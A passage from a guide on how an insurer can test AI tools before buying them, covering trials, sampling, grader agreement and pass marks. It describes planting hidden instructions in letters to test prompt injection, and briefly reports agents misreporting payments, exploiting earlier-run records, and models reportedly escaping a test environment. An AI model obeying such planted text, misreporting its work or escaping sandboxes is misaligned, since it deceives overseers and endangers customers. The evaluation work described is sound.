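| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

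The true speedup is therefore probably larger than the table shows. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold from the experiment.

A survey avoids this problem but again depends on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR doubts that the effect is that large. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

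For a buyer, the practical lesson is to compare work with and without the tool early, before staff come to depend on it.

### Can a trial keep up with new models?

Vendors replace their models every few months, so a trial may be out of date before it ends. The published trials support this objection. The Colorado results appeared in March 2026, about two years after Llama 3 came out. DWP's trial ended in March 2025, and its report followed ten months later. A buyer that waited for results like these before adopting anything would always be using old models.

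A buyer can instead run the trial while introducing the tool. Few organisations give new software to everyone on the same day, so the buyer can choose at random who gets it first. The Department for Business and Trade came close to doing this when it gave about 30% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. It could have compared their work with that of similar staff who were not chosen. The comparison would have had to include licence holders who never opened Copilot, since dropping them would have left mostly the keen ones. The department did not make this comparison in its evaluation, and instead held a focus group with six people who had no licence.

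The insurer can randomise by letter, which is even easier. Its software could hide Rowan's suggestion on a random 5% of letters, or 100 a day. After 20 working days, it would have 2,000 letters that handlers had sorted without help. Experienced colleagues could grade a sample of letters sorted with and without the suggestion, not knowing which were which, and the software could record how long each took to sort. Handlers don't choose their letters, so they couldn't keep the ones they wanted Rowan's help with out of the trial, as the developers in METR's study did.

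This design could miss some of Rowan's effect on handlers. They may learn from the suggestions they see, or lose practice because of them, and either would change how they sort the other 5%. The insurer could check for this by having some handlers work without Rowan for several weeks. Comparing how much work each group completes in a day would also show whether saving time on letters leads to more work getting done.

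A buyer can run a small experiment alongside the live one. Nava, which built a chatbot for caseworkers, combined a 14-week pilot with a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers saw AI-generated answers to hypothetical client questions. The insurer could show its handlers old letters with suggestions it knows to be wrong and count how many they correct, which it couldn't responsibly do with customers' live claims.

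Much of what the insurer measures this way remains useful when the vendor replaces the model. The insurer still knows how accurate its handlers are without help, how long they take to check a suggestion, and roughly what k and c are. Suppose a new version of Rowan gets 90% of the test letters right. If k stays at 98% and c at 35%, about 92% of letters should reach the right team. But handlers may check less carefully once the tool is usually right, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If c fell to 10%, about 89% of letters would reach the right team. The insurer should therefore measure c again soon after the change and keep using the hidden 5% to measure how much the new version helps.

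## How does a buyer build tests that represent its own work?

A buyer builds a representative test by drawing cases at random from its own records, having experienced staff agree on the right answers, and deciding how much worse some errors are than others. Few organisations do all of this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies of working agents had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. At 70% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

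### Start from the decision

The insurer first writes down that it wants to decide whether to pay for a model that proposes a team for each letter. Many teams skip this step. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into action. One interviewee had asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how far its answers rest on the customer's documents. Nobody would say whether they would withdraw it.

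The teams interviewed in early 2025 often couldn't tell whether a low score came from the prompt, the model, its settings or the search that finds documents. Better models would not have solved this problem. Van der Maden and colleagues advise the teams to change one thing at a time and log the results. A buyer has an easier task because it can refuse a product without knowing why it failed.

Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system and noted their impressions. The study defends this practice, and spending an afternoon feeding letters to a model is a good way to find out what to measure. One participant turned such impressions into a list of explicit criteria. But impressions are a poor basis for the purchase, since two managers who try different letters can easily reach opposite conclusions.

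The insurer also needs to know how well its staff do the job now. Its handlers get 80% of letters right overall, but they may do much worse on some kinds. A few handlers who didn't help write the answer key could sort the test letters at normal speed. According to *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 39% of the teams surveyed compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

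The insurer's 83% rule applies to handlers using the model, which only a pilot can measure. The letter test comes earlier and needs its own rule. In Rowan's pilot, handlers kept 98% of the right suggestions and corrected 35% of the wrong ones. If they did the same with a new model that sorts a share T of the letters correctly, 83% of letters would reach the right team when

0.98T + 0.35(1 − T) = 0.83

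This gives a T of about 76%, so the insurer could refuse to pilot any model that scores lower. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a good pilot. Larch got 78% of the letters right on its own, but the handlers who used it reached only 81%.

### Draw the cases from real records

The population is every letter the model would see in use. The insurer should take a full year of the post room's log, because storms and holidays change the post, and draw the test letters from it with random numbers. Handlers asked for examples would probably remember the strange letters, and a manager preparing a demonstration might choose neat ones.

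Each letter should go into the test as it arrived, including any crooked scans and attachments. The insurer must remove anything that staff added later, such as a routing stamp, or the model could score well by reading the answer. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar advantage when its inputs included treatments that doctors had already started. Some customers write five times about one claim, so the insurer might draw claims first and then take one letter from each. It would then have to give more weight to letters from claims with many letters, because each had a smaller chance of being chosen.

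People often describe their work as simpler than it is. One company told Lu and colleagues that it needed to convert Word documents into a structured data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the job also meant working out the phases of a clinical trial, extracting rules, matching them to form fields and checking the constraints. They spent about a month with each company and usually revised the tasks three or four times. The insurer might similarly discover that handlers always send letters from one garage to the fraud team, although nobody wrote that rule down.

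### Oversample rare letters and weight them back

A purely random sample contains few rare letters, and those may be the ones that cause the most trouble. Suppose 95% of the insurer's letters are routine. The other 5% come from solicitors or are in a foreign language. The insurer receives about 500,000 letters in a year of 250 working days, and it draws 500 from each group to test a new model:

| | Routine | Unusual |
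|---|---|---|
| Letters in a year | 475,000 | 25,000 |
| Test letters | 500 | 500 |
| Real letters that each test letter represents | 950 | 50 |
| Sorted correctly | 90% | 60% |

The model got 750 of the 1,000 test letters right, but 75% is not its expected score in the post room, because half the test letters were unusual. To correct for this, the insurer multiplies each group's score by its share of the real post:

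(0.95 × 90%) + (0.05 × 60%) = 85.5% + 3% = 88.5%

A random draw of 1,000 letters would have included only about 50 unusual ones, and chance could easily have moved their score by 14 points either way. With 500, the margin is about 4 points. In exchange, the margin on the overall score grows from 2 points to about 2.6, because the test now contains fewer routine letters. (The total number of letters the insurer needs is a separate calculation.)

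The insurer can group letters by language, by type, or by whether they are typed or handwritten. It must be able to count each group in the full year's post, because it needs the group's share to weight it. Each letter must belong to only one group, even if, like a letter from a Polish solicitor, it could fit two. Each group also needs enough letters of its own, so more groups aren't always better. A new group is worth adding if the model might do much better or worse on it, or if mistakes there are more serious.

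The insurer may also want a minimum score for each group, since an overall score of 88.5% can hide a 40% error rate on unusual letters. Staff scores can help set that minimum. If handlers get only 55% of the unusual letters right, a model that gets 60% right is an improvement.

Some types of cases are too rare for one buyer to test properly. Bielick and colleagues suggest that hospitals pool test data with similar institutions, or use the model only for common cases and leave rare ones to people. The insurer could send every letter in a language it rarely receives straight to a handler, and leave those letters out of the test because the model would never process them.

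### Agree on the right answers

The handlers' past decisions would make a poor answer key, since even a perfect model would match only about 80% of them.

For some tasks, past decisions are the best answers available. Lu and colleagues asked agents to choose 6 of 24 applicants for an internship and compared their choices with the company's real interview list. Across all the hiring tasks, no combination of model and harness scored above 39 out of 100. The agents may have chosen badly, but with criteria such as a "passion for cutting-edge technology", a second recruiter might not have picked the same six people either. A buyer with a task like this should ask a second expert to do it before blaming the model.

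The insurer writes a scoring guide for the letters that covers what each team handles, what to do with a letter about two claims, and examples of borderline cases. Two experienced handlers then choose a team for each letter without seeing each other's choices or any model's output. A third handler settles disagreements.

Anthropic describes a good test task as one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the insurer's two handlers disagree on 15 of the first 100 letters, the guide probably has a gap, and they should fix it before grading the rest. Sometimes both handlers are right because either the motor team or the injury team could deal with the letter, and the key should then accept both answers. The insurer shouldn't throw out every disputed letter, since the test would then be easier than its real post.

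Standards can also change during a project. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues demanded better output once they saw what agents could do. Raising the standard is reasonable for a company improving its product, but in an acceptance test it changes the pass mark after some candidates have taken the test. The insurer should finalize the guide before it runs any model. If it later finds a real mistake, it can correct the key and rescore all the candidates.

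### Count severe errors separately

The insurer's pass rule treats every wrong team as equally bad. Yet a query about a cracked phone screen can wait a day, while a letter from a family whose house has burned down can't. Suppose that, per 1,000 letters, Rowan makes 190 errors, 40 of which delay something urgent. Larch makes 220 errors, but only 10 are urgent. If an urgent error is w times as harmful as an ordinary one, the total harm is

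Rowan: 150 + 40w

Larch: 210 + 10w

The totals are equal when w is 2. If the insurer thinks an urgent error is more than twice as bad, Larch does less harm, even though it makes more mistakes. The insurer doesn't have to agree on an exact weight, only on which side of 2 it lies. (These are errors before handlers correct any, so the pilot should count urgent ones separately too.)

Weights work badly for the worst errors, because enough good results can outweigh almost any error. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) scores agents on 220 workplace tasks. Each result gets up to 1 point for completing the task, minus penalties for any risks it created. The penalty is 1 point for breaking a privacy or authorisation rule and 0.4 for a wrong format. A result passes only if the task is complete and there is no penalty. Of 2,348 results that fully completed the task, 113 (4.8%) still failed because of a penalty,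 such as one for citations that nobody could verify.

But even this scoring can rank a dangerous agent above a safer one. Suppose one agent completes 99 of 100 tasks perfectly but pays a stranger without permission in the remaining one. A second agent completes all 100 but gets the format wrong in three. Most insurers would prefer the second agent, but the first scores higher on both measures, averaging 0.99 points and passing 99% of the tasks, compared with 0.988 points and 97% for the second.

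The insurer therefore needs separate limits for severe errors, which accuracy elsewhere cannot offset. These include revealing one customer's personal data to another and obeying instructions hidden in a letter. The insurer may not need to test for the first error if its software accepts only one of twelve team names from the model, because the model then cannot disclose a customer's medical history.

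Ordinary post contains hardly any hidden instructions, so the insurer has to plant them. It could copy 200 real letters and add an instruction in tiny print to each copy for any AI system to send the letter to the payments team. If the model sends the original to the household team and the copy to payments, it probably followed the instruction. Running each original twice would show how often the answer changes by chance. The insurer should report these results separately from the 88.5%, because the planted letters are not a random sample of its post.

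### Check a model before using it as a grader

A simple program can grade the sorting test by comparing the proposed team with the answer key. Free text, such as a two-sentence summary of each letter, is harder to grade. A letter can have many good summaries, and a measure of similar wording can be badly wrong, since "the customer accepts the offer" and "the customer does not accept the offer" have similar wording but opposite meanings. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, built a model that suggests how to resolve warranty claims and assessed it with both automated similarity scores and human evaluation.

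Another option is to have a language model grade the summaries against written criteria. This is much cheaper than paying people to read them all, but the insurer first has to find out whether the grader agrees with its staff. Suppose two handlers grade 200 summaries and settle their differences, and the grader then marks the same summaries:

| | Handlers accept | Handlers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
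| Grader accepts | 154 | 16 | 170 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 178 summaries, or 89%. That sounds good, but a grader that accepted everything would agree with the handlers on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the grader accepted 85% of summaries at random and the handlers accepted 80%, they would agree on (0.85 × 0.80) + (0.15 × 0.20), or 71%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that the grader covers:

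(0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The table also shows that the grader is too lenient, which kappa alone does not show. It accepted 16 of the 40 bad summaries. This leniency makes the differences between products look smaller. If one model writes good summaries 80% of the time and another 60%, the grader would accept about 85% of the first model's summaries and 74% of the second's, so a gap of 20 points would look like 11. The insurer can correct for known grader errors, but a better grader is safer.

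Model graders vary a lot in how well they agree with people, and a fair assessment compares that agreement with the agreement between two people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judged whether responses broke particular rules. Its kappa with people was 0.71, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.76, so it was nearly as good as another person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between grader and expert and 0.54 between two experts. The experts themselves found the categories hard to apply, so the remedy there is a clearer scoring guide, and a different grader would hardly help.

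*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving software, and this grader was the weak point. It approved 43% of the suggestions that people had rejected. Adding one sentence that asked for more cautious judgments raised its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48, while human experts averaged 0.72 with each other. The researchers call the grader a practical substitute for people because it reaches 67% of human agreement. That seems generous for a purchase, where the grader's remaining mistakes could easily decide between two similar products.

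Giving the grader a correct answer probably makes grading easier. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a grader that had a reference answer matched the human verdict on 92.67% of 300 answers. The insurer could have handlers list the two or three facts that a summary of each test letter must contain, and ask the grader only whether the summary includes them.

Model graders also have known biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour their own writing and that the order of two answers can sway them. Repeating the grading doesn't solve this. In one study, two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that barely tracked people's ratings. The insurer should choose a grader from a developer that isn't competing for the contract, and have it mark each summary separately, without seeing the vendor's name. It should also check the grader on summaries from every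 candidate, since a grader can be strict with one model and lenient with another. Anthropic also recommends asking about one criterion at a time and letting the grader answer "Unknown".

### Test agents in a copy of the workplace

Suppose the insurer later considers an agent that settles small claims. It would read the letter, look up the policy, pay the customer and write a reply. The insurer can't try this on live accounts, so it needs a copy of its claims system with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. The agent should have the same tools and permissions as in real use. If the test copy lets it pay £10,000 when the real limit is £500, or leaves out a database it would normally search, the test will measure performance on a different job from the one the agent would do.

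The grader should first check what changed in the system, because an agent may write that it has paid the customer when it hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, whose success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For each test claim, the insurer can compare its records before and after the run to check that the agent made exactly one payment, for the right amount, to the right person, and changed no other record. The insurer can then grade the letter to the customer, which should match what the agent did.

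Anthropic generally advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find good routes that the test's designers hadn't thought of. But an insurer should still search the log for access that the agent didn't need, because an agent could read a neighbour's medical file on the way to a correct payment and the final records would still look perfect.

Every run has to start from a fresh copy of the system. Otherwise the second agent might find the first one's payment already there, or learn from it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of earlier attempts.

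The copy also needs to be isolated from the real systems and, unless the job requires it, from the internet. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An office agent is far less likely to attempt this, but a configuration mistake that connects the test to the live payment system could be just as expensive.

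The insurer should read some of the failed runs before it trusts a low score. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One reason was that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness. Having a handler complete each test claim by hand first also helps, because a claim that no handler can settle in the copy is probably missing something.

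Reading the runs can also raise policy questions. The same model once "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's rules that gave the customer a better result. The insurer has to decide whether it would want an agent that pays claims to use loopholes to benefit customers in the same way.

### Where invented cases help

Invented cases are useful when real ones don't exist or are too sensitive to use. For example, the insurer has no letters yet about a product it will launch next spring, and it can't send real medical reports to a vendor that hasn't signed a data agreement. Whoever writes an invented letter also knows the right answer, and can change one detail at a time to see which details affect the model's answer.

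Invented cases can be too tidy. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, tested a system that extracts facts such as injury severity from insurance files. They started from computer-generated patient records and had a language model write the clinical notes, phone transcripts and adjusters' notes. Two pharmacists checked 14 of the extracted variables. Accuracy was at least 4 out of 5 in every category, although they agreed with each other only moderately.

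These files were easier than real ones. The model wrote each claim's phone transcripts, letters and adjusters' notes from one master profile, so names, dates and medical details matched. The documents were plain text, with the document type in the file name. Lieberthal and colleagues list scanning errors and inconsistent terminology among the difficulties of real claims, and they plan a comparison with real documents. The result is good evidence that the method works on clean files, but an insurer shouldn't expect the same accuracy from its own archive.

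The insurer can measure how much easier its invented letters are than real ones by running a model on, for example, 100 of each about burst pipes. If the model gets 95% of the invented letters right and 82% of the real ones, the insurer can still use the invented letters to find particular weaknesses, but shouldn't count them towards the overall score.

### Choose the candidates and treat them equally

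The insurer can't run the full test on every model on the market, and Hudson points out that many models come from companies that a bank has no contract with. Public results can shorten the list. Several of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used leaderboards this way, although none ran large public benchmarks to evaluate their own products.

Seventeen of the 41 work activities in Hudson's scheme have no public benchmark. The insurer could begin by removing models that do badly on every relevant benchmark, can't read scanned pages or cost too much. It could then test the remaining five or six on 100 invented letters. The letters contain no customer data, so the insurer can run this round before its security checks. Since they are easier than real letters, the insurer should drop only the models that do clearly worse than the rest.

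Public bodies must also treat competing vendors equally. Helsedirektoratet's *Rating the offered AI systems*, guidance from Norway's health directorate, suggests that hospitals use their own data to test the systems on offer. It warns that if a hospital has already tested one vendor's complete system, that vendor may have an advantage. The hospital then has to give the other vendors the same information and a similar chance to show their products, which can take a long time.

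A private insurer may have no such legal duty, but a fair comparison still helps it choose well. If Rowan is already in use when the contract comes up for renewal, its vendor knows which letters cause trouble. The handlers may also have grown used to Rowan's suggestions, so they should write the answer key without seeing them. The insurer can give every vendor the same practice letters, with answers, and when one vendor asks a question, it can send the reply to all of them. The vendors should never see the test letters, so the practice letters must be different.

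A shared harness may suit one product better than another, so the insurer can treat vendors equally without using identical settings. It could give each vendor two weeks to adjust its product on the practice letters, and then test all the products on the same letters with the same limits on cost and response time.

Helsedirektoratet says a buyer that can't test a product on its own data before signing can consider a clause that lets it end the contract if the system does not perform as expected on that data. The insurer should attach its scoring guide and pass rule to such a clause to avoid a later dispute about what "as expected" means.

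## How many test cases are enough to accept or reject a model?

A buyer needs enough test cases to tell a model that meets the buyer's limit from one that doesn't, and the number depends mostly on how close the two models' scores are. A few hundred cases can be enough to detect a 10-point difference, but a 3-point difference often takes 1,000 or more. To show that a serious failure happens less than 1% of the time, a buyer needs about 300 cases with no serious failures.

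### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a model sorts 340 of 400 randomly drawn letters correctly, or 85%. On a different 400 letters it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. For a share p of n cases, the standard error, which measures this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate about 95% of the time. The 85% score therefore has a margin of error of 3.5 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many letters.

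*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this standard error beside every score. The formula works less well on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests and found that, with 100 cases, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every case right on a 20-case test, the formula absurdly gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

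Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that common statistics software can calculate. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%, which is much more believable. For 340 out of 400, it is 81.2% to 88.2%, almost the same as the simple formula gives. The insurer might as well use Wilson throughout, since it will also want scores for small groups of letters.

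The interval also depends on what the buyer wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report from February 2026, separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The insurer cares about next year's letters, so it needs the second, which has wider intervals. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that narrows these intervals by estimating how hard each question is. NIST fitted it to results from 22 language models. A buyer with two or three candidates would have much less data for checking the statistical model's extra assumptions.

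### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose a second model sorts 324 of the same 400 letters correctly, or 81%. If the insurer had only the two totals, it would divide the first model's 4-point lead by the standard error of the difference, which is 2.7 points. The result, 1.5, is below 1.96, the conventional threshold for a significant difference.

But the insurer has both models' answers to every letter:

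| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 302 | 38 |
| First model wrong | 22 | 38 |

Only the 60 letters that one model got right and the other got wrong can separate them. If the models were equally good, those letters should split about evenly, like 60 coin tosses. They split 38 to 22, and

z = (38 − 22) / √60 = 2.1

The difference is barely significant in this paired test, and was not significant in the unpaired one. An exact calculation for coin tosses, however, gives a 5.2% chance of a split at least this uneven, slightly above the usual 5% limit. Pairing improves precision because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and Miller calls this gain "free".

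Rowan got 30 more letters right than Larch out of 1,000. If exactly one model was right on 150 of the letters, Rowan on 90 and Larch on 60, z is 2.4 and the lead is fairly convincing. If exactly one was right on 300, split 165 to 135, z is 1.7 and it isn't. The insurer has to count these letters, because the two scores alone don't show whether the lead is convincing.

The same idea gives the size of a test in advance. Let d be the share of cases that only one model gets right, and δ the smallest lead worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ, with a 5% risk of finding a difference between equal models, Miller's formula comes to roughly

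n = 7.85 × d / δ²

If d is 15%, the insurer needs about 1,300 letters to detect a 3-point lead and about 330 to detect a 6-point one. Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point lead. When there are many candidates, the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

### Where to put the pass mark

The insurer has decided that a model must sort at least 76% of letters correctly to be worth a pilot. If it passes any model that gets at least 760 of its 1,000 test letters right, a model whose true rate is exactly 76% will pass about half the time, and slightly worse models will often pass too.

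A false acceptance means passing a model that is worse than the buyer's limit, and a false rejection means failing one that is good enough. A higher pass mark reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections:

| Model's true rate | Chance of passing with a mark of 760 | Chance of passing with a mark of 783 |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 8% | under 1% |
| 76% | 51% | 5% |
| 78% | 94% | 42% |
| 80% | over 99% | 92% |
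| 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

Engineers plot such figures as an operating characteristic curve, which shows a test's chance of accepting a product at each level of true quality. In practice the curve rises gradually. Adding test cases makes it steeper and brings it closer to the curve of a perfect test, which would jump from 0% to 100% at the limit.

If the pass mark had been 783, Larch's score of 780 would have failed, and the insurer would have saved the cost of a pilot that Larch went on to fail. Even so, 760 may be the better mark for this test, because the pilot that follows can catch a weak model, while a good model that fails the letter test gets no second chance. If the letter test were the last check before signing a contract, the insurer should prefer 783.

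### Showing that a serious failure is rare

For severe errors, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a letter, the insurer wants a rate close to zero. If a model fails on 1% of such letters, its chance of passing all n of them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 letters. Passing all 299 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. The 200 planted letters suggested earlier aren't enough, because passing all of them shows only that the rate is under about 1.5%.

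Requiring a perfect run can reject good models. A model whose true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of handling 299 letters without a failure. The insurer would wrongly reject it in about one test out of four.

Factories have long had this problem with batches of components. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan by two numbers, the items to sample and the most defective ones the buyer will tolerate among them. Here are three plans that all limit false acceptance to 5% at a failure rate of 1%:

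| True failure rate | 299 cases, no failures allowed | 473 cases, 1 allowed | 628 cases, 2 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | passes 74% of the time | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The insurer has to choose a plan before the test. If it planned for 299 letters, saw one failure and then added 174 more, it would give the model a second chance to pass, which the 5% does not account for.

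The vendor has an interest in the plan too. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) lists the two risks as the purchaser's and the supplier's. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for its statistics software, advises both sides to agree on an acceptable defect rate and a higher rate that the buyer will not tolerate. In the table these rates are 0.1% and 1%. The second plan's 174 extra cases cut the vendor's risk of an unfair rejection from 26% to 8%, so a vendor that trusts its model should be glad to pay for them.

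Testing can't establish very low failure rates at a reasonable cost. Showing that failures are below 1 in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 cases without a failure. For an error that must be that rare, the insurer should rely on software that blocks it, such as a payment limit, and test that software.

### Cases that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Five letters about one burst pipe are not independent, because a model that misreads the first will probably misread the others. Miller found that accounting for such clusters of related cases tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

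Statisticians measure the similarity within clusters by the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if cases from one source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m cases per source, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the insurer's 1,000 letters came from 200 claims with five letters each, and ρ were 0.5, the factor would be 3. The test would be only as precise as one with 333 letters from separate claims, and the margin on Rowan's 81% would grow from 2.4 points to 4.2. The insurer should therefore take only one letter from each claim.

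*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks. For school mathematics problems generated from templates, the standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

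Software can correct the margin afterwards, but only if there are enough sources to compare. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from a single project, the usual correction produced 95% intervals that never contained the true score. An insurer that takes every test letter from one branch has the same problem, because its data can't show how much branches differ. The insurer can instead use an estimate of ρ from earlier tests. In Qiu's programming example, results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

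### Running the same case several times

An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time if the runs are independent. But they often aren't. One agent might have a 90% chance of getting each claim right, while another always gets nine claims out of ten right and always gets the tenth wrong. Both score 90% in a single run. If the insurer ran 100 claims five times each, the first agent would get about 59 claims right in all five runs and the second would get 90.

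The second agent is usually easier to use, because staff can learn which claims not to give it. NIST found a similar contrast between two kinds of problem on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on any one question about a table of data, but less so on any one formal logic question.

Repeated runs also make the average score more precise, but only by reducing the variation between runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 points to 7.5. Rowan would gain far less, because it gave unsteady answers to only a tenth of the letters in the insurer's weekly checks. Even unlimited reruns would shrink the margin on 1,000 letters only from 2.4 points to 2.2. The insurer should spend its money on more letters instead. It also can't count five runs of the same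 400 letters as 2,000 cases.

Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers steadier is a bad idea unless the buyer will use that setting in daily work. Miller points out that a lower temperature can change the score and even make the average less precise.

### Stopping a test early

If Rowan is doing very well after 400 letters, stopping there could save the buyer from paying two handlers to agree on answers for another 600. But checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result looks significant increases the risk of finding a false difference. With two equally good models and five evenly spaced checks at the usual limit of 1.96, that risk rises from 5% to 14%.

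A group sequential test fixes this by planning the checks in advance and using a stricter limit at each one. For five checks, a common version sets the limit for z at 2.41 each time, which brings the overall risk back to 5%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this method to results for 206 models that read images, and could estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points using a fifth of the benchmark. That reduction was possible because the benchmark is large. The insurer's 1,000 letters give a margin of about 2.5 points, so the insurer would need all of them to reach the same precision.

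The insurer can test even fewer letters by stopping once the model is clearly above or below the limit. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a method that allows a check after every letter and works like a series of fair bets. The insurer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the model is right more than 76% of the time. It might multiply its money by 0.80/0.76 after each right answer and by 0.20/0.24 after each wrong one. If the true rate is 76%, these bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The insurer can therefore accept the model as soon as the money reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of false acceptance.

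A model that is right 81% of the time, like Rowan, would typically reach £20 after about 430 letters. With a model that is right 78% of the time, like Larch, the money would tend neither to grow nor to shrink, and the insurer would probably use all 1,000 letters without reaching a decision. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, notes the same limit when comparing models, since telling apart two with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark.

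A tester using Bayesian methods can instead stop once its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions hold whatever the stopping rule. That is true of what the data imply given the starting assumptions, but stopping this way doesn't limit how often a buyer will accept bad models, so it suits measuring a score better than enforcing a pass rule. With either approach, the letters must be tested in random order. If the insurer starts with January's letters and stops early, it will have tested the model mostly on letters about winter storms.

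### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

So far, this section has assumed that the answer key is right. When a language model grades free text, its errors shift the score, and adding test cases doesn't correct the shift. In the insurer's check on 200 summaries, the lenient grader accepted 154 of the 160 good ones (a sensitivity of 96.25%) and rejected 24 of the 40 bad ones (a specificity of 60%).

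The share of summaries the grader accepts is the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it lets through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader accepts 78% of 5,000 summaries by a new model, the corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.9625 + 0.60 − 1), or 68%, which is 10 points lower than the grader's rate.

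*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a margin of error for the corrected figure. Here the margin is about 10 points either way, even with 5,000 summaries. Most of it comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 40 bad summaries. If the handlers had graded 200 of the new model's summaries themselves, the margin would have been 6.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tried did better than using the same number of human labels directly, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

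With a better grader, one that accepted 155 of the 160 good summaries and rejected 38 of the 40 bad ones, the margin would have been about 3.4 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader nearly that good. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers then corrected GPT-5.4's results on more than 65,000 pairs. With too few labels, the formula can give impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity based on three labels gave three corrected rates below zero.

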